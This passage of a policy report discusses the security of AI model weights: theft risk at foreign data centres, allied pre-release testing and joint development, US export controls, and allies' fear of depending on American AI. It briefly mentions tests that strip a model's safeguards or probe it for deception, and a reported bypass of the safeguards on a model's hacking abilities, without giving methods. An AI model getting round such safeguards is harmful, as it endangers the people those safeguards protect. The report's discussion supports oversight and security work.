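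One weak site can outweigh several strong ones. Suppose a developer keeps its weights in four data centres at home, and each has a 1 percent chance of losing them in a given year. If the risks are independent, the chance of at least one theft is

1 − 0.99^4 = 3.9 percent.

Adding a foreign site with a 5 percent chance raises it to

1 − 0.99^4 × 0.95 = 8.7 percent.

The developer could reduce this risk by securing the foreign site to the same standard as its domestic sites, including encryption that the local administrator cannot bypass. RAND's higher security levels would be harder to reach where the developer does not control who enters the building. The host government could also send police into the site, which no domestic thief can do.

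Data centres face a risk of attack as well as theft. Brookings' *The national security implications of building frontier AI data centers overseas* warns that they may attract adversaries who want to harm a rival. An attack would interrupt the service, but it would not give the attacker the weights, and the developer would still have other copies.

### Testing institutes and joint development

Allied governments also want to examine models before release. Since 2024, Britain's AI Security Institute has tested models from Anthropic and OpenAI before their release. Testers can do most of this work by sending requests to models running on the developer's own servers, including versions without the usual refusals.

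Some tests require deeper access to the model, such as those that retrain it to see how easily its safeguards come off or examine its internal activity for signs of deception. The developer can run these tests itself at the tester's request, or let the tester's vetted staff run them on the developer's premises. Both options keep the weights with the developer, but they make the tester less independent of the company it is testing.

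Testers would still learn secrets, such as flaws in a model's safeguards or the capabilities of an unreleased system. A spy among them could pass these on, as May passed on data about reactors. May could also carry away a sample of uranium, but a tester who never has the weights file can take only what they learn from using the model.

Joint development would carry more risk, because researchers who help build a model need to know how it works. One partner could supply chips and electricity while another did the research, but the first would then contribute fewer ideas. Giving an ally's researchers a real part in the work would mean sharing algorithmic insights, which the owner could not take back.

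Urenco's partners eventually agreed to supply their centrifuges to enrichment plants in the United States and France as sealed "black boxes", which the plants can operate without learning the design. Similarly, an ally could run a sealed copy of a model without seeing its weights. This works for an ally that wants to use the technology, but not for one that wants to help improve it.

Partners in a joint AI project would also need to settle what each side keeps if the project ends. Britain expected continued access after the war because of an agreement that Congress had never seen. A public agreement approved by legislatures would have been harder to ignore.

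### American rules on exporting weights

The United States first controlled the export of model weights in January 2025, in the last days of the Biden administration. The AI Diffusion Rule required licences to export advanced chips and the weights of the most advanced models, according to GAO's *U.S. Department of Commerce, Bureau of Industry and Security* (2026). The bureau, known as BIS, runs the Commerce Department's export controls.

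The rule covered closed models trained with at least 10^26 operations. According to the law firm alert *BIS Announces New Regulatory Framework for AI*, officials would normally approve licences to send the weights to 18 listed partners and normally refuse them for everywhere else. The list included every country through which the secrets described above had leaked: Britain, Canada, Japan, Norway and the Netherlands. These countries were also among the most useful American allies, so the leaks do not make the list a mistake, but a country's place on it was no substitute for checking the company or laboratory that would receive the weights.

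The rule still allowed developers to store the most advanced weights abroad only under strict security conditions, according to the law firm Sandler, Travis & Rosenberg. The rule also exempted open-weight models, as well as closed models less powerful than the best open ones, even if they had passed the 10^26 threshold. A strong open-weight release such as Kimi K3 would therefore have exempted some closed models from its controls.

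The rule divided the world into three groups for access to chips. According to *Silent Saboteurs* (Goujon, Reynolds and Larsen, 2025), the 18 partners had almost unrestricted access, China and other countries under American arms embargoes had almost none, and everyone else faced limits. The middle group included Switzerland, several members of the European Union and the Gulf states. A large American cloud company could place no more than 7 percent of its advanced computing capacity in any one of these countries, and had to keep at least half in the United States.

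The rule never took practical effect because the Trump administration announced on 13 May 2025, two days before companies had to comply, that it would not enforce it. Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026) notes that industry and American allies had protested. But the text stayed in the regulations, as GAO pointed out a year later, so they still included a licence requirement that officials had been told not to enforce. BIS sent a replacement to the White House for review in February 2026 and withdrew it in March, according to Chemical Facility Security News' *BIS Withdraws AI Action Plan Final Rule* (2026).

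On 12 June 2026 the Commerce Department ordered Anthropic to get a licence before giving any foreign person access to either of two models, Mythos and Fable, after a report that researchers had found a way around the safeguards on the models' hacking abilities. Mayer Brown's *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (2026) explains that the order applied even to Anthropic's foreign employees in the United States. The order also treated remote use of a model as an export.

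That was a sharp change from the older position, which the November 2026 alert *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule on Remote Access to Supercomputing Capabilities* summarises. A company exported software if it let foreigners download it, but not if they only used it on an American server. This matches the distinction between a model's file and its answers. The June order did not make that distinction, perhaps because officials were worried that hackers could do damage with the answers alone.

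On 26 June the department exempted certain trusted partners, their foreign employees and Anthropic's foreign employees from the order for Mythos. On 30 June it lifted the restrictions on both models, as Miller (2026) reports in *Trump administration lifts Claude Mythos 5, Fable 5 export restrictions*.

In November 2026, the new rule on remote use of chips also formally repealed the Diffusion Rule, which "has never been enforced", according to the Bureau of Industry and Security's *Addressing Remote Access to Advanced Semiconductors* (2026). Morrison Foerster reports that the repeal removed the export category created for model weights.

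American export law therefore no longer has a specific category for weights, but a developer may still not be free to send them anywhere it likes. The June order relied on general powers over emerging technologies and over exports that might reach foreign military intelligence. Commerce could try to use those powers again, although Mayer Brown considers their use against a model unprecedented, and an Anthropic customer has challenged the order in court.

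The administration also has a separate framework for frontier models, based on an executive order of June 2026. The framework was still unpublished in October, so allied testing institutes could not plan around it. *The Many Open Questions* (Conner, 2026) lists among the unknowns whether it prevents developers from sharing models with foreign governments.

### The allies' fear of dependence

The June order reminded allies that access to a model hosted in another country can end overnight. Anthropic could not quickly block only foreigners, so it turned off both models for everyone, including American customers. Nothing suggests that Washington was targeting its allies. But when Mythos began to return on 26 June, Anthropic announced that the approved users were American organisations that run and defend critical infrastructure. An allied power company that relied on the model to find flaws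 in its software would have had to wait.

Dependence may also be an aim of American policy. Goujon and colleagues infer that the Diffusion Rule was partly meant to make the world rely on American AI infrastructure before China could make enough chips to offer an alternative. An American official might see this as a way to limit China's influence over allies, but an ally could reasonably worry about losing bargaining power.

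Cold War allies had the same concern about American protection. President de Gaulle doubted that the United States would risk its own cities to defend Paris, and France tested its own bomb in 1960. Britain had given up its own ballistic missile to buy the American Skybolt, but Washington cancelled Skybolt in 1962 because of its cost and poor test results. Dependence on the United States turned out to be tolerable for Britain, but only after a political crisis in which President Kennedy agreed to sell it Polaris missiles instead.

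Allies have begun to fund alternatives. In February 2025 the European Commission announced a €20 billion fund for very large AI data centres, and Britain set up a Sovereign AI Unit the same year. These sums are small compared with what the leading American companies spend, and most of the chips will probably still be American.

Allies also sometimes resist American controls when they think the controls will backfire. Japan and the Netherlands had limited sales of chipmaking equipment to China, but in early 2025 they still allowed their companies to service machines already installed there. According to Goujon and colleagues, the companies argued that Chinese engineers would otherwise take over the work, and that visits by their staff showed them how China's factories were progressing. The companies also earn money from servicing, as Toshiba Machine did from its sale, but here the governments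 knew about the work and had decided to allow it.

Giving allies the weights would reduce their dependence less than it might seem, because they would still need chips to run the model, and the weights would be out of date within months unless the owner kept sending new versions. Each new version would also give thieves another chance to steal the weights. A sealed copy in the ally's country, with a binding promise from the owner not to turn it off without notice, would address much of the concern about suddenly losing access. It would not satisfy an ally that feared a long dispute with Washington, because the owner could keep the promise but stop supplying better models.
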